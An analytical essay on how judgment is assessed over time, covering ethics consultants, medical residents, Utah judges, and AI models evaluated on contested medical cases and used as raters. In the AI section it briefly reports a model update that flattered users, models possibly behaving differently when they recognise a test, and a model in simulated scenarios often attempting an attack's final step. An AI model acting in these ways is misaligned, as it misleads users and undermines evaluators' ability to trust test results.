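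Frush and Curlin are right that a fair meeting isn't enough, because everyone could have a turn to speak without anyone asking what the man meant by his remark to his daughter last winter. But their own standard, the patient's health, doesn't settle the case either. It supports continuing treatment if he is likely to recover, but gives little guidance on how much his remark should count if he isn't. They accept that reasonable people disagree about how far to pursue a patient's health, so two consultants following their advice could firmly recommend opposite things.

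An assessor could then grade the reasoning. Frush and Curlin want consultants to give their reasons openly and to present opposing arguments without caricature. A defender of the procedural view could accept both demands, and a rater who would have advised the daughter differently could still check whether the ethicist met them. ECQAT's third element already covers both. Raters may, however, rate an analysis lower when they dislike its recommendation. Researchers could measure this bias by giving raters two versions of the same note that differ only in the final recommendation, a method similar to the one Caplan and colleagues used to measure outcome bias.

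## Following the same practitioner over time

A hospital ethicist may have only three cases a year to show an assessor, but a resident works beside supervisors almost every day. A hospital can therefore collect dozens of small observations of a resident before making any important decision about them. In medical education, the best-known form of this approach is programmatic assessment, which Cees van der Vleuten and Lambert Schuwirth developed.

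Each observation in such a programme is too weak to support a decision on its own. *On the issue of costs in programmatic assessment* explains that programmes use single observations only to inform learners, not to pass or fail them, and leave promotion and graduation to a committee. The more serious the decision, the more evidence the committee needs. *Where the rubber meets the road* calls this proportionality and pairs it with triangulation, combining what different methods show about the same person.

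According to *Assessment Fit for (More Than One) Purpose?*, Van der Vleuten often compared the observations to pixels. Some dots of colour in an impressionist painting look wrong up close, but they matter little from further away, where the picture is clear. Combining many observations similarly reduces the effect of random errors, but not of errors that all the supervisors share, such as those caused by a reluctance to criticise.

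### One resident's year

Dr. Osei, a hypothetical doctor, is in her second year of internal medicine. In September a supervisor watches her explain a treatment to a patient and then discusses it with her. This is a mini-CEX, a short observation that covers skills such as history taking, communication and clinical judgment, according to *The educational impact of Mini-Clinical Evaluation Exercise (Mini-CEX)*.

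The supervisor also gives an entrustment rating, which records how much supervision the practitioner needed rather than how good she was. *Implementation of Core Entrustable Professional Activities in the Internal Medicine Clerkship* (Lister, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-point version for medical students. A 1 means the supervisor did the task while the student watched, a 3 means the supervisor helped from time to time, and a 5 means the student did it and the supervisor double-checked only the key elements. *There is no "too small" for frequent workplace-based assessment* (Tessmann, Marty and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that a mini-CEX programme needs only about half as many observations when supervisors use an entrustment scale.

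By June, Osei has 30 ratings from 11 supervisors. Her average was 3.2 in the first half of the year and 4.0 in the second. Two supervisors, writing five months apart, commented on her meetings with families. One noticed that she accepted the first relative's account, and the other that she proposed a plan before asking what the patient himself had said. Either comment alone could describe a bad day, but together they suggest a habit that would have mattered in the ventilator case.

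A competency committee of senior doctors then reads Osei's file. Such committees also see examination results and, more recently, data from patients' electronic records, according to *Validity in the Era of Competency-Based Health Professions Education*. Osei's committee promotes her but asks a supervisor to sit in on her family meetings for another three months, a need that her average of 4.0 did not show.

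### How many observations are enough

Lister and colleagues estimated that one rating from each of five supervisors gives a reliability of 0.80 when assessing how Minnesota medical students take a history and examine a patient. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single rating has a reliability of about 0.44, which is high for one brief observation.

Other estimates are less favourable. Tessmann and colleagues, who collected 3,936 ratings of 295 anaesthesia residents in Switzerland, needed 12 ratings (three activities, each rated by four supervisors) to pass 0.7. Reaching 0.8 would take six activities, or 24 ratings, though the paper gives the total as 12. For American surgical trainees, *Reliability test of a smartphone-based measurement tool* puts the number for 0.8 at 10 procedures in the second year and 15 to 17 in later years. Lister and colleagues also cite research across several institutions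 in which the number needed ranged from 3 to more than 560, so a hospital can't safely use another hospital's figure.

The Minnesota and Swiss estimates also come from small groups with unusually complete records: 72 of 398 students in Minnesota and 20 of 295 residents in Switzerland. The median Swiss resident had only 8 ratings from 3 supervisors in five months. Minnesota students averaged 25 ratings during the eight-week placement, whereas five ratings on each of the 13 core tasks would be 65.

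Who gives the ratings also matters, because many ratings from one admiring supervisor mostly measure that supervisor's opinion. In Switzerland, 47% of the ratings came from supervisor-resident pairs with at least four ratings.

Because Osei has improved, her average for the whole year, 3.6, is out of date, though it is more dependable than her average for the second half. Her committee needs the recent ratings to judge what she can do now, and the earlier ones to see whether she is still improving.

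### Whether ratings predict later practice

Chen, Mylod and colleagues (2025), in *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*, followed 1,349 American doctors from training into their first year of practice. They compared the doctors' ratings from six months before graduation with 87,885 patient surveys. Doctors who had scored at least 3.5 out of 5 for communication received the top overall mark from 83.2% of patients, compared with 79.7% for doctors who had scored lower.

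The difference is statistically significant but small. Doctors' survey scores had a standard deviation of about nine points, so if they followed a normal curve, a doctor from the higher-rated group would score higher than one from the lower-rated group about 61% of the time. The sample was also narrow. Chen and colleagues started with 51,147 trainees but could follow fewer than 3%, mainly because most took jobs at places that didn't use the same survey company.

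Evidence on complications and deaths is mixed in the three studies of surgeons that Chen and colleagues describe. Kendrick and colleagues found no association between combined ratings and complications or deaths within 30 days of an operation, while Smith and colleagues found an association with complications after repair of the aorta. Wirtalla and colleagues used machine learning to search many patterns of ratings and found that some individual ratings were associated with deaths and complications. Such a search can produce associations by chance, so this finding would be more convincing if it held in a new group of surgeons.

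Even a perfect rating of a physician could predict only a little about what happens to patients. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* attributes 5% of the variability in patients' likelihood of dying to the physician and 12% to the hospital. A perfect rating would therefore correlate with that likelihood at only about 0.22, the square root of 0.05.

Written records can contain warnings that do not show up in averages. In 2005 Maxine Papadakis and colleagues compared the medical school records of 235 doctors whom state medical boards later disciplined with those of 469 other doctors. The odds of finding unprofessional behaviour in the record were three times as high for the disciplined doctors. But discipline is rare, and if one doctor in 200 faces it, tripling the odds raises the risk to about 1.5%, which justifies closer supervision but not dismissal. The study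 concerned conduct, such as irresponsibility, so it is weaker evidence on whether comments can predict poor clinical judgment.

A committee's decision depends heavily on what supervisors write. *Shaping the right conditions in programmatic assessment* treats that decision as the end of a chain of inferences that starts with an observation. A comment such as "pleasant to work with" breaks the chain at the start, because nobody can tell what the supervisor saw.

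### How the record goes wrong

Supervisors often pass trainees they know are weak, a problem known as failure to fail. Nancy Dudek and colleagues interviewed clinical supervisors about it in 2005. The supervisors said they had too little documentation, didn't know what to document, expected an appeal, and had no remedial training to offer.

Programmatic assessment should make it easier for supervisors to be honest, because they only have to record what happened and the committee makes the decision. But supervisors and trainees know that the ratings count towards that decision. *An evaluation of programmatic assessment across health professions education using contribution analysis* stresses that small assessments help people learn only if those people regard them as low-stakes. Ratings at graduation tend to be lenient, which is one reason Chen and colleagues used the ratings from six months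 earlier. They suggest that some programme directors mistake the recommended level of 4 for a graduation requirement, which would give those directors a strong reason to enter a 4.

A hurried supervisor may also give the same rating on every item. If ten supervisors each do this on a form with seven headings, the committee receives 70 ratings that reflect only ten overall impressions. Like the halo effect, this makes the form look more reliable than it is. The Minnesota form limits this problem by using one rating and two comments, one on strengths and one on areas for improvement.

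Committees can anchor on a trainee's early reputation. Suppose Osei, a resident, has a bad October and her supervisors start watching her more closely. She and another resident each make a noticeable mistake in 10% of their tasks, but supervisors observe 40 of her tasks and only 10 of his, so her file will contain about four mistakes and his about one. A committee that counts mistakes without counting observations will think its early doubts about her were right. One safeguard would be to have a member read only the last six months of the file and write down a judgment before the discussion.

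Using one form for both feedback and judgment creates another conflict. Osei learns most from a supervisor who writes bluntly about a meeting that went badly, but the supervisor may soften the comment if a committee will read it. *Assessment in the context of problem-based learning* argues that when no single result decides anything, learners can concentrate on learning instead of gaming the assessment. But they still have some reason to game it. In both Minnesota and Switzerland, trainees open the rating form, and nothing prevents them from doing so mainly after tasks that went well.

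Rare, serious errors are the hardest to catch. A resident who makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 tasks has only a 3% chance of making one during 30 observed tasks. Supervisors would have to observe about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing one. Even an observed mistake could go unnoticed in the average, since one rating of 1 alongside twenty-nine 4s lowers the mean only from 4.0 to 3.9. Hospitals therefore need a separate process for serious incidents, even though this gives a single event a lot of weight.

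These are mostly arguments about what can go wrong, and there is little long-term evidence on how often it does. *Assessment in competency-based medical education for anesthesiology* cites a review by Weller and colleagues, who found that most studies of workplace assessment were small, took place at a single centre, and lacked long follow-up and measures of patient safety.

### Utah's judges from one term to the next

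Utah separates feedback from judgment more. Under the Utah Legislature's *Judicial Performance Evaluation Amendments* (2026), the state's Judicial Performance Evaluation Commission evaluates most judges in the third and fifth years of a term. It may consider earlier evaluations but must give most weight to the current term. Under the 2022 rules, reproduced in the commission's *2023 Report to the Community* (2023), the midterm report was meant to help the judge improve and went to the judge and to senior figures in the courts. The later report became public only if the judge decided to seek another term.

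The commission has released a study by University of Utah graduate students that seems to show this works. According to the press release in Utah Business, average scores have risen since 2012, and judges who went through several evaluation cycles scored markedly higher in later terms than in their first. Judges with much lower scores than their peers were 25% more likely to step down. The commission's director called the evaluations "pivotal in enhancing judicial performance".

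Average scores can rise without any judge improving if low scorers leave. If eight judges score 4.5 and two score 3.5, the average is 4.3. When the two lower-scoring judges leave, it rises to 4.5. Departures are common enough in Utah to have some effect. Of the 72 judges who completed a retention evaluation for the 2022 election, nine (12.5%) did not appear on the ballot, compared with about 3% in Colorado's 2024 cycle, though some of the nine may have left because of age or health. Voters kept all 63 who did appear. But if the students measured the same judges across terms, selective departure can't explain why those judges scored higher later.

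Regression to the mean weakens another of the study's claims, that judges who receive feedback on their weaknesses do better in later evaluations. A very low score usually reflects some bad luck, such as which lawyers answered the survey. If the average score is 4.4 and the survey's reliability is 0.6, a judge who scores 3.9 should expect about 4.1 next time, even without feedback.

However, if low scores push judges out, the judges who stay had, as a group, slightly better luck than average in their first term, so regression to the mean should lower their scores a little. A rise in their scores therefore needs another explanation.

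Rating inflation is one possible explanation. If respondents became more generous after 2012, judges would score higher in their second term than in their first even if they hadn't changed. Gill and Oganesyan report that the survey also changed, from 58 questions in 2012 to 29 in 2014. The commission could check for both effects by comparing first-term judges across years. If new judges in 2022 scored higher than new judges in 2012, respondents had become more generous, the survey had become easier to score well on, or Utah had appointed better judges.

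Judges may also improve because they gain experience. Utah evaluates nearly all of its judges, so there is no comparison group without feedback. The commission has to identify judges who miss the midterm standard. The best available test might compare those who narrowly miss it with those who narrowly meet it, but very few judges may score that low.

The claim that low scorers leave more often is easier to believe, though the size of the difference is unclear. If 10% of judges normally step down, "25% more likely" could mean that 12.5% of low scorers do, or that 35% do. *The Salt Lake Tribune*'s "Only one Utah judge on this year's ballot received a negative review" (2026) reports that judges with negative reviews usually retire, which keeps the review private.

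In 2026 Judge Trent Nelson became the first judge in a decade to stay on the ballot after a negative review, in which all 13 commissioners found that he didn't meet the standards. Gehrke (2026) reports in *Despite being targeted by conservatives, voters keep Utah Justice Jill Pohlman* that Nelson was trailing 54% to 46% in early returns and that only two judges had lost a retention vote since 1985. If low scores do lead judges to retire, the reviews probably remove more weak judges privately than voters do.

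Nelson's case also shows how hard it can be to combine sources. He said courtroom observers had been "universally positive", but some survey respondents called him impatient and demeaning. The observers may have seen him on good days, or the respondents may have remembered the bad ones. More ratings from either group wouldn't show which explanation is right.

Comparing a judge's results across terms is about to become harder. The 2026 law gives Utah its first new set of performance measures since 2008, and IAALS reports that the law also allows more flexible rating scales. Unless the commission keeps some of the old questions, it won't be able to tell whether a judge's score rose because the judge improved or because the survey became easier.

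### When the practitioner is an AI model

A judge who returns for a second term is the same person, but an AI model's developer may replace it within months, sometimes under the same product name. The model's behaviour also depends on the instructions, tools and stored information it works with. A hospital that wants a record of how well an AI system judges should therefore track the model and its setup together and note every change to either.

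Even a modest update can change how a model behaves. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the change within days because the model had begun to flatter users. A new training signal based on users' ratings probably contributed. OpenAI explained in May that its usual tests and a trial with users had looked good, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, so their overall impression was a better warning than the scores.

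A model can also get worse without being retrained. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that three faults in the systems running its Claude models had lowered the quality of some answers over the previous weeks. In the worst hour, one fault affected 16% of requests to one model. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the problems that users were reporting, and a test on the day of release would not have detected them either.

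An AI model can change far more between versions than a committee would expect a resident to change in a year. In AISI's simulated scenarios, for example, Mythos 5 often attempted the final step of an attack, while Mythos 5.1 almost never did. Mythos 5's record would have been a very poor predictor of how Mythos 5.1 behaved. A good record for Mythos 5.1 also doesn't guarantee that the next version will behave as well.

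A competency committee can't have Osei repeat a family meeting with last year's judgment, but a developer that keeps an old model can run it and the new one on the same cases. The totals alone may mislead. If the old model gives acceptable advice in 180 of 200 cases and the new one in 182, the new one may have corrected 12 of the old failures and introduced 10 others. If all 10 involve patients who can't speak for themselves, a hospital that uses the model for such patients gets worse advice than before.

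Testers can also give an AI model thousands of cases, enough to find errors that 30 observations of a resident would almost certainly miss. This helps only if the test cases resemble real ones and the model doesn't behave differently because it recognises a test. Watching real conversations avoids both problems, but reviewers need time to judge the advice and learn what happened to the patients. Chen and colleagues used patient surveys from a doctor's whole first year of practice. By the time an AI model had a comparable record, its developer might have replaced it.

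Speed matters more for a model than for a resident. If Osei habitually accepts the first relative's account, this affects only her own patients, and her colleagues may notice, but an update that gives a model the same habit reaches every hospital using that version at once.

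## Testing AI systems on cases that divide experts

Before a hospital can compare two models' advice, someone must decide which answers are good, and this is hardest when experts disagree. Suppose ten ethicists read the ventilator case. Six recommend a limited trial of further treatment and four recommend stopping now. An evaluator then asks three language models for advice on the case, ten times each.

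An evaluator could want a model to give the answer that most experts gave, to give each answer as often as the experts did, or to recognise that the case is contested and explain why.

| Model's ten answers | Match with majority | Distance from spread | Recognises the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recommends a trial, as if this were obvious | 100% | 0.4 | No |
| Recommends a trial six times and stopping four times, as if each were obvious | 60% | 0 | No |
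| Always recommends stopping, but explains why ethicists disagree | 0% | 0.6 | Yes |

Distance here is the share of answers that would have to change to reproduce the experts' split. Each model ranks first on one aim, so the ranking depends on which aim the evaluator chooses. Script concordance scoring is a compromise, because it gives minority answers some credit but gives the most popular answer the most.

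### When the majority is the standard

At the St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Conference, specialists vote on treatment questions that the evidence doesn't settle. In August and September 2025, Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda put 81 questions from that year's conference to Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 (*Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, 2026). Between 61 and 69 experts had voted on each question. The models chose the experts' most popular option 54% to 64% of the time. On questions with at least three options, they chose one of the top two 77% to 89% of the time.

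The researchers measured the strength of the experts' consensus as

strength = 100 × (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where p is the share of experts who chose the most popular option and k is the number of options. If 60% choose one of three options, the strength is 40. Each extra point multiplied the odds that a model matched the experts by 1.04, so 40 points multiplied them by almost five.

Oseledchyk and colleagues conclude that models amplify the prevailing evidence and show significant limitations where it is ambiguous. But individual human experts would also match the panel less often on questions that divide it. When 95% of the panel gives the same answer, a member picked at random matches that answer 95% of the time. When only half the panel agrees, the match rate falls to 50%. To show that models handle contested questions worse than experts, the study would have to compare them with individual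 panel members.

The number of options also affects how the models compare with guessing. The models matched the majority on 65% of two-option questions, which was not significantly better than guessing. They matched it on 42.6% of questions with five or more options, compared with 18.8% expected from guessing.

An oncologist on the team also reviewed the 40 questions on which no more than two models had matched the experts. In 18, the models had missed or misread evidence, for example by overlooking a major trial. In 14, their answers were defensible, and in eight they raised a point that the panel had underweighted. A score based on the majority doesn't distinguish between these groups, but giving credit for every minority view would have excused some of the 18 errors. Another oncologist might have sorted the questions differently.

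Developers can also raise a model's agreement with a majority without improving its judgment. Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 on 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy. The models' agreement with the majority of five physicians, measured by kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.32. The researchers then revised the prompts until they could not get any more answers to match the majority's, which raised the kappas to between 0.73 and 0.82.

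They measured this improvement on the same 44 cases, so it may not carry over to new ones. In one case, the original question was whether a surgeon could operate on a nine-year-old whose teacher had brought her in with a broken elbow. The reworked question was whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", which pointed to the issue the model had missed.

### Fifty dilemmas, 25 physicians and 12 models

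In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with the whole spread of physicians' answers. Their test, VALUEPRISM, has 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options that favour different values. One concerns a baby born at 25 weeks with severe bleeding in the brain. The parents want all treatment to continue, while several clinicians think the procedures have become disproportionate. GPT-5.2 drafted the cases. Physicians reviewed 110 of them, rejected 60 and edited nearly half of the remaining 50.

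Twenty-five US physicians then chose an option in every case. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.244, so they agreed only modestly more often than chance, and in 24 cases neither option won more than 70% of them. The researchers measured each split by its entropy:

H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share choosing the first option. Entropy is 0 when everyone chooses the same option and 1 when they split evenly. The physicians' median was 0.855, which corresponds to a split of 18 to 7.

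In January 2026 the researchers asked 12 models about each case ten times, at a setting that allows answers to vary. Eleven of the 12 had a median entropy of zero, meaning that each gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half the cases. The models' answers also varied no more on the cases that divided physicians most (average correlation −0.005), though a correlation is hard to detect when a model's answers hardly vary.

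No single model reproduced the physicians' spread, but that doesn't show that models are more rigid than physicians. Nobody asked the physicians the same question ten times, and a physician might also give the same answer each time. It is fairer to compare the 12 models with the 25 physicians as groups. The priorities that the researchers inferred for the models differed from one another about as much as the physicians' did.

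The consistency largely held when the wording changed. In a further test of three models, rephrasing part of a case changed fewer than 9% of answers, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the case unchanged. Reversing a value-laden detail, such as which treatment the patient preferred, changed 23%. The models therefore responded to the content of the cases, but they usually kept the same recommendation even after such a reversal, which other facts in the case may sometimes have justified.

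Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, also found that models were consistent but disagreed with one another. In this audit, published in October, five models answered each of 60 yes-or-no ethics dilemmas three times, with no reference answers. Each model gave the same answer all three times in 85% to 100% of cases, partly because the researchers chose a setting that suppresses variation.

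The models disagreed in 27 of the 59 cases that all five answered, with a kappa of 0.55. In 13 of those 27, only the answer from Llama-3-8B, a small and older model, differed from the rest, so the other four models disagreed in 14.

The dilemmas had a median length of 18 words, and no trained ethicist helped to write them. An 18-word version of the ventilator case could hardly include both of the man's remarks. Short cases leave out many of the details that divide people, so the models may have agreed more than they would on full cases.

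### Inferring values from choices

VALUEPRISM also estimates how much weight a physician or model gives to four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (fairness). Each option has a tag for each value: +1 if it promotes the value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Subtracting the second option's tag from the first's gives a difference, Δ. The model of choice is then

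ln(p / (1 − p)) = wA × ΔA + wB × ΔB + wN × ΔN + wJ × ΔJ

where p is the probability of choosing the first option and each w is the weight on one value.

Suppose a frail patient wants to go home but would be safer in hospital. Sending him home promotes autonomy and violates nonmaleficence, and keeping him does the reverse, so ΔA is 2, ΔN is −2, and the other two differences are 0. If an AI system's weights are 0.2 for autonomy and 0.5 for nonmaleficence, the right-hand side is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, and the system sends him home 35% of the time. A case like this shows only the difference between two weights, so software estimates the four weights that best fit the system's choices in all 50 cases.

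The researchers then turn the weights into shares that add up to 100%:

share of a value = e^(w / 0.262) ÷ the sum of the same term for all four values

The researchers chose 0.262 because it best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision makers. If the system in the example also had weights of 0.3 for beneficence and 0.1 for justice, its shares would be 50% for nonmaleficence, 23% for beneficence, 16% for autonomy and 11% for justice.

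These are the estimates for the physicians as a group and for four of the models:

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

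Eight of the 12 models were no further from the group's profile than 95% of individual physicians were. The exceptions were GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro.

This is less reassuring than it sounds because each physician's profile rests on only 50 choices. Chance therefore makes physicians look more different from one another than they are, which widens the range that counts as normal. In a second analysis, which pulled noisy individual estimates towards the group average, the probability that eight of the 12 models fell outside the physicians' range was at least 88%.

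Falling within the range also doesn't show in which direction a model differs from the physicians. In the published profiles, 12 of the 25 physicians gave autonomy more weight than any other value, but none of the models did. Six models gave it less weight than any physician did.

All of these results depend on how the cases were tagged. When physicians tagged the cases again, two of them chose the same tag only 59% of the time, and only six of the 12 models kept the same top value under the new tags. The ranking of the models by distance from the physicians changed less.

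The profiles also go out of date. In July 2026 the researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six of the 50 cases. Its weight on autonomy had doubled to 12%, and it now fell just inside the physicians' range.

### Recognising what the dispute is about

When answers have a natural order, a score can also take account of how far apart they are. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models judge the urgency of a health problem on four levels: staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to an emergency department now. Five emergency physicians, from a panel of 20, rated each case that needed new labels. On 217 cases, the physicians agreed barely more often than they would have by chance.

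One of the researchers' scores, the Wasserstein distance, adds up the gaps between the cumulative shares of answers. Suppose that two physicians choose 24 to 48 hours and one chooses each of the other levels, while a model chooses 24 to 48 hours every time:

| Share of answers at this level or a less urgent one | Home | Weeks | 24–48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Model | 0 | 0 | 1 |
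| Gap | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The distance is 0.8, so the model's answers would have to move by 0.8 of a level on average to match the spread of the physicians' answers. In April 2026 the researchers asked 12 models about each case five times, and the models' average distances ranged from 0.82 to 0.96.

Pooling the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced the distance to 0.74. More than half the pooled answers still fell on a single level in 91.2% of the cases, while the physicians' answers were similarly concentrated in 8.3%. This contrast is somewhat exaggerated because the researchers chose cases on which these physicians disagreed, and five other physicians would probably have agreed more often.

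Linzmayer and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.4 could identify the source of a dispute. The model read each of the 217 cases and the physicians' ratings, named the question that divided the physicians, and chose a level. For 20 of the most divisive cases, an emergency physician who had not been on the panel chose a level, described the uncertainty, and then rated the model's account of it.

The physician agreed with the model's level in only ten of the 20 cases but rated its account at 4.75 out of 5 on average, and never below 4. In one case, a person had pupils of different sizes after a head injury. The physician agreed with the model's account that the answer depended on whether the difference was new, but chose the emergency department, while the model chose staying at home. Scoring only the level would have missed how much they agreed on. The physician also matched the panel's median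 level in just six cases, so a mismatch on these cases is weak evidence of poor judgment.

The prompt told the model that physicians disagreed, so the experiment doesn't show that the model can tell a contested case from a clear one. In a separate check, the researchers added false ratings showing disagreement to 40 cases on which the real physicians had been unanimous. GPT-5.4 chose the right level in 18 of the 20 cases suitable for home monitoring, but in only 14 of the 20 emergencies. The researchers thought the false ratings had influenced some of the errors. A fairer test would mix contested and clear cases without telling the model which were which.

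### One answer, many answers or a set of options

If 18 of 25 physicians would recommend one treatment and seven the other, the recommendation a patient receives depends on which physician they see. If patients instead relied on a model that always recommended the majority's choice, none would receive the minority recommendation. This is the best argument for a model that reproduces the profession's disagreement.

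For an individual patient, though, such a model would be hard to defend, because two people with the same illness and wishes could get different advice from a random draw. Few people would accept a judge who drew lots to match the spread of her colleagues' sentences. Some of the seven physicians may also have misread the case, and the model would copy their mistakes.

Judges should be consistent so that like cases are treated alike and rulings are easier to predict and challenge. But a judge hears only some of the cases, and an appeal court can correct her. Linzmayer and colleagues note that millions of people put health questions to AI systems every day. If one model becomes the default, its weighting of values affects all of them. Chandak and colleagues call this a "deployment monoculture" and point out that patients can already get other views from a care team or a second physician.

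A hospital could consult several models with different priorities, but whoever chose the models and counted their votes would be making a value judgment too.

When a model sets out the options, it leaves the decision to the people whose values are at stake. In the ventilator case, it could explain that the answer depends on what the man meant last winter and help the daughter think about it. This works less well when someone has to act quickly. A person whose pupils look unequal after a head injury needs to know whether to go to hospital, and a balanced list of considerations could cause a dangerous delay.

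For most advice, it seems best for AI systems to give consistent recommendations, note when experts disagree, and identify which fact or preference would change the recommendation. Patients in the same situation would then get the same advice, and any difference in advice would have a reason. Current models do part of this. In VALUEPRISM, they usually mentioned values on both sides before choosing, but that is not the same as noting that physicians disagree. It is less clear that they give enough weight to a patient's wishes, since reversing a value-laden detail changed only 23% of answers.

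### Claims that models lack practical wisdom

Two benchmark studies from 2026 report that models fall well short of professional judgment. In their study of urban planning, Deng and colleagues describe a "phronetic deficit", meaning a lack of Aristotle's practical wisdom, and "wickedness paralysis", in which a model lists every consideration but doesn't commit to a decision. For example, when asked about a planning exception that set neighbourhood character against affordable housing, models typically concluded that the decision should balance everyone's interests.

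The scores are weak evidence for a general deficit. Of the 25 models, 22 were open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the other three were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Deng and colleagues expected frontier models to score higher.

The part of the test described as the most direct measure of practical wisdom asks for a technical term, such as "multiple nuclei model" for a city with several centres. The models averaged 37.9% on it. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 82.7% on the American version and 17.3% on the Chinese one. This difference seems to reflect a gap in knowledge or a problem with the format more than a lack of wisdom.

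AI models don't always avoid choosing when a case divides experts. When Chandak and colleagues stopped requiring ten of their models to choose, about 99% of the answers still recommended one of the two options. But those prompts offered a choice between two specific actions, which may make it easier to commit.

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on 413 business decisions set in Europe. Forty-seven professionals wrote the tasks from their own experience and gave each one a checklist of what a good answer should cover. A model solved a task if it met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 on a general rubric. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the tasks, followed by GPT-5.5 with 51.3%. Human experts solved 92.4%.

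Two features of the design widen that gap. The people who wrote the human answers, which cover only 33 tasks, had also written the tasks and checklists, so they knew which points would earn credit. Task writers also had to rewrite each task, about 30 times on average, until Claude Haiku 4.5 met no more than 60% of the checklist, which selected tasks that at least one model did badly on.

On the general rubric, which doesn't depend on the author's list, the experts averaged 4.33 and Fable 5 averaged 4.14. Evaluators often differed over quality, too, with a correlation of only 0.29 between two evaluators' rubric scores for the same answer.

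The rankings are better evidence that the experts gave better answers than the models. Two evaluators ranked the answers to each of the 33 tasks without knowing who or what had written them, and they put the human answer first in 74% of their rankings. Arnal and colleagues, who work for Sovrano AI, gave the models a single prompt, with no tools or files and no chance to ask questions. The rankings therefore compare written advice on a fixed set of facts and don't test an executive's judgment in finding out what else she needs to know.

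## AI models as raters

Two evaluators could rank the answers to 33 business tasks by hand, but larger tests need more scores than experts have time to give. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) compared ten AI models on 300 cases from a South African public hospital. Each diagnosis needed four scores, for a total of more than 10,000. They estimate that a panel of two specialists costs $2 to $40 per case just to make a diagnosis, while the most expensive AI model costs about 50 cents. They therefore gave most of the scoring to AI raters.

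An AI rater also avoids some human errors. If the model scores each answer in a new conversation, the previous candidate's answer can't affect the score. The model doesn't get stricter as a session goes on, whereas examiners in one OSCE did.

### An AI jury beside two panels of doctors

*Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team built and checked these raters. For each case, two specialists agreed on their own diagnosis and then scored one AI model's work from 1 to 5 on its main diagnosis, the alternatives it considered, its reasoning and the patient's safety. Three AI raters (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3) scored the same work. The researchers gave them the specialists' diagnosis as a standard, but not the patient's record, and averaged their scores.

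Agreement with the specialists is hard to interpret without knowing how well other doctors would have agreed with them. A second set of panels therefore re-scored 30 of the AI diagnoses, using the same information as the AI raters:

| Compared with the first panels | AI jury | Second panels |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, main diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Rank correlation, reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 |
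| Rank correlation, safety | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Severe errors about safety | 4.2% | 16.7% |

The jury's ranking of the diagnoses matched the first panels' ranking more closely than the second panels' ranking did. But the jury was about a point stricter than the first panels and rarely gave a 5.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. With only 30 diagnoses, the second panels' true correlation for the main diagnosis could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.67. The second panels made at most two severe errors, defined as scoring a diagnosis at least three points safer than a first panel that considered it dangerous.

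Using a jury of three AI raters gave little protection against severe errors. At least one rater made such an error on eight diagnoses, and at least two did on five of those. The jury's error rate was higher than the 3.2% for o3 alone. Some of the eight were not simply mistakes by the AI raters. In one, the specialists had marked a diagnosis down for omitting tuberculosis, which it had included. In another, the specialists knew a stroke patient's age, which affects treatment, but the AI raters did not.

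To correct the jury's strictness, the researchers used 330 human-scored diagnoses to fit a conversion from AI scores to human scores. The method, isotonic regression, can stretch or compress the scale but never reverse the order of two scores, so it removed the average one-point gap but couldn't correct a wrong ranking. It also narrowed the difference between the best and worst diagnosticians from 29% to 13%, because the scores rose while the maximum stayed at 5.

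The AI raters favoured models from their own company by no more than 0.04 points on average. This is reassuring because, in the legal experiment, Claude models rated answers written by another Claude model. But the hospital raters had an easier task than a doctor making a diagnosis, because they could compare each answer with one that specialists had already given. The study therefore supports using AI raters to apply experts' judgment to more answers, but not to replace that judgment.

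### When senior doctors disagreed with the panels

A rater that uses a panel's diagnosis as its standard will repeat the panel's mistakes. Bassett and colleagues took the 20 cases in which the AI models' diagnoses differed most from the panel's and asked the most senior specialists to diagnose them again. The AI jury then scored the models and the original panels against the senior specialists' diagnoses. Nine of the ten models scored higher than the panels, which averaged 2.57, compared with 3.29 for GPT-5.1.

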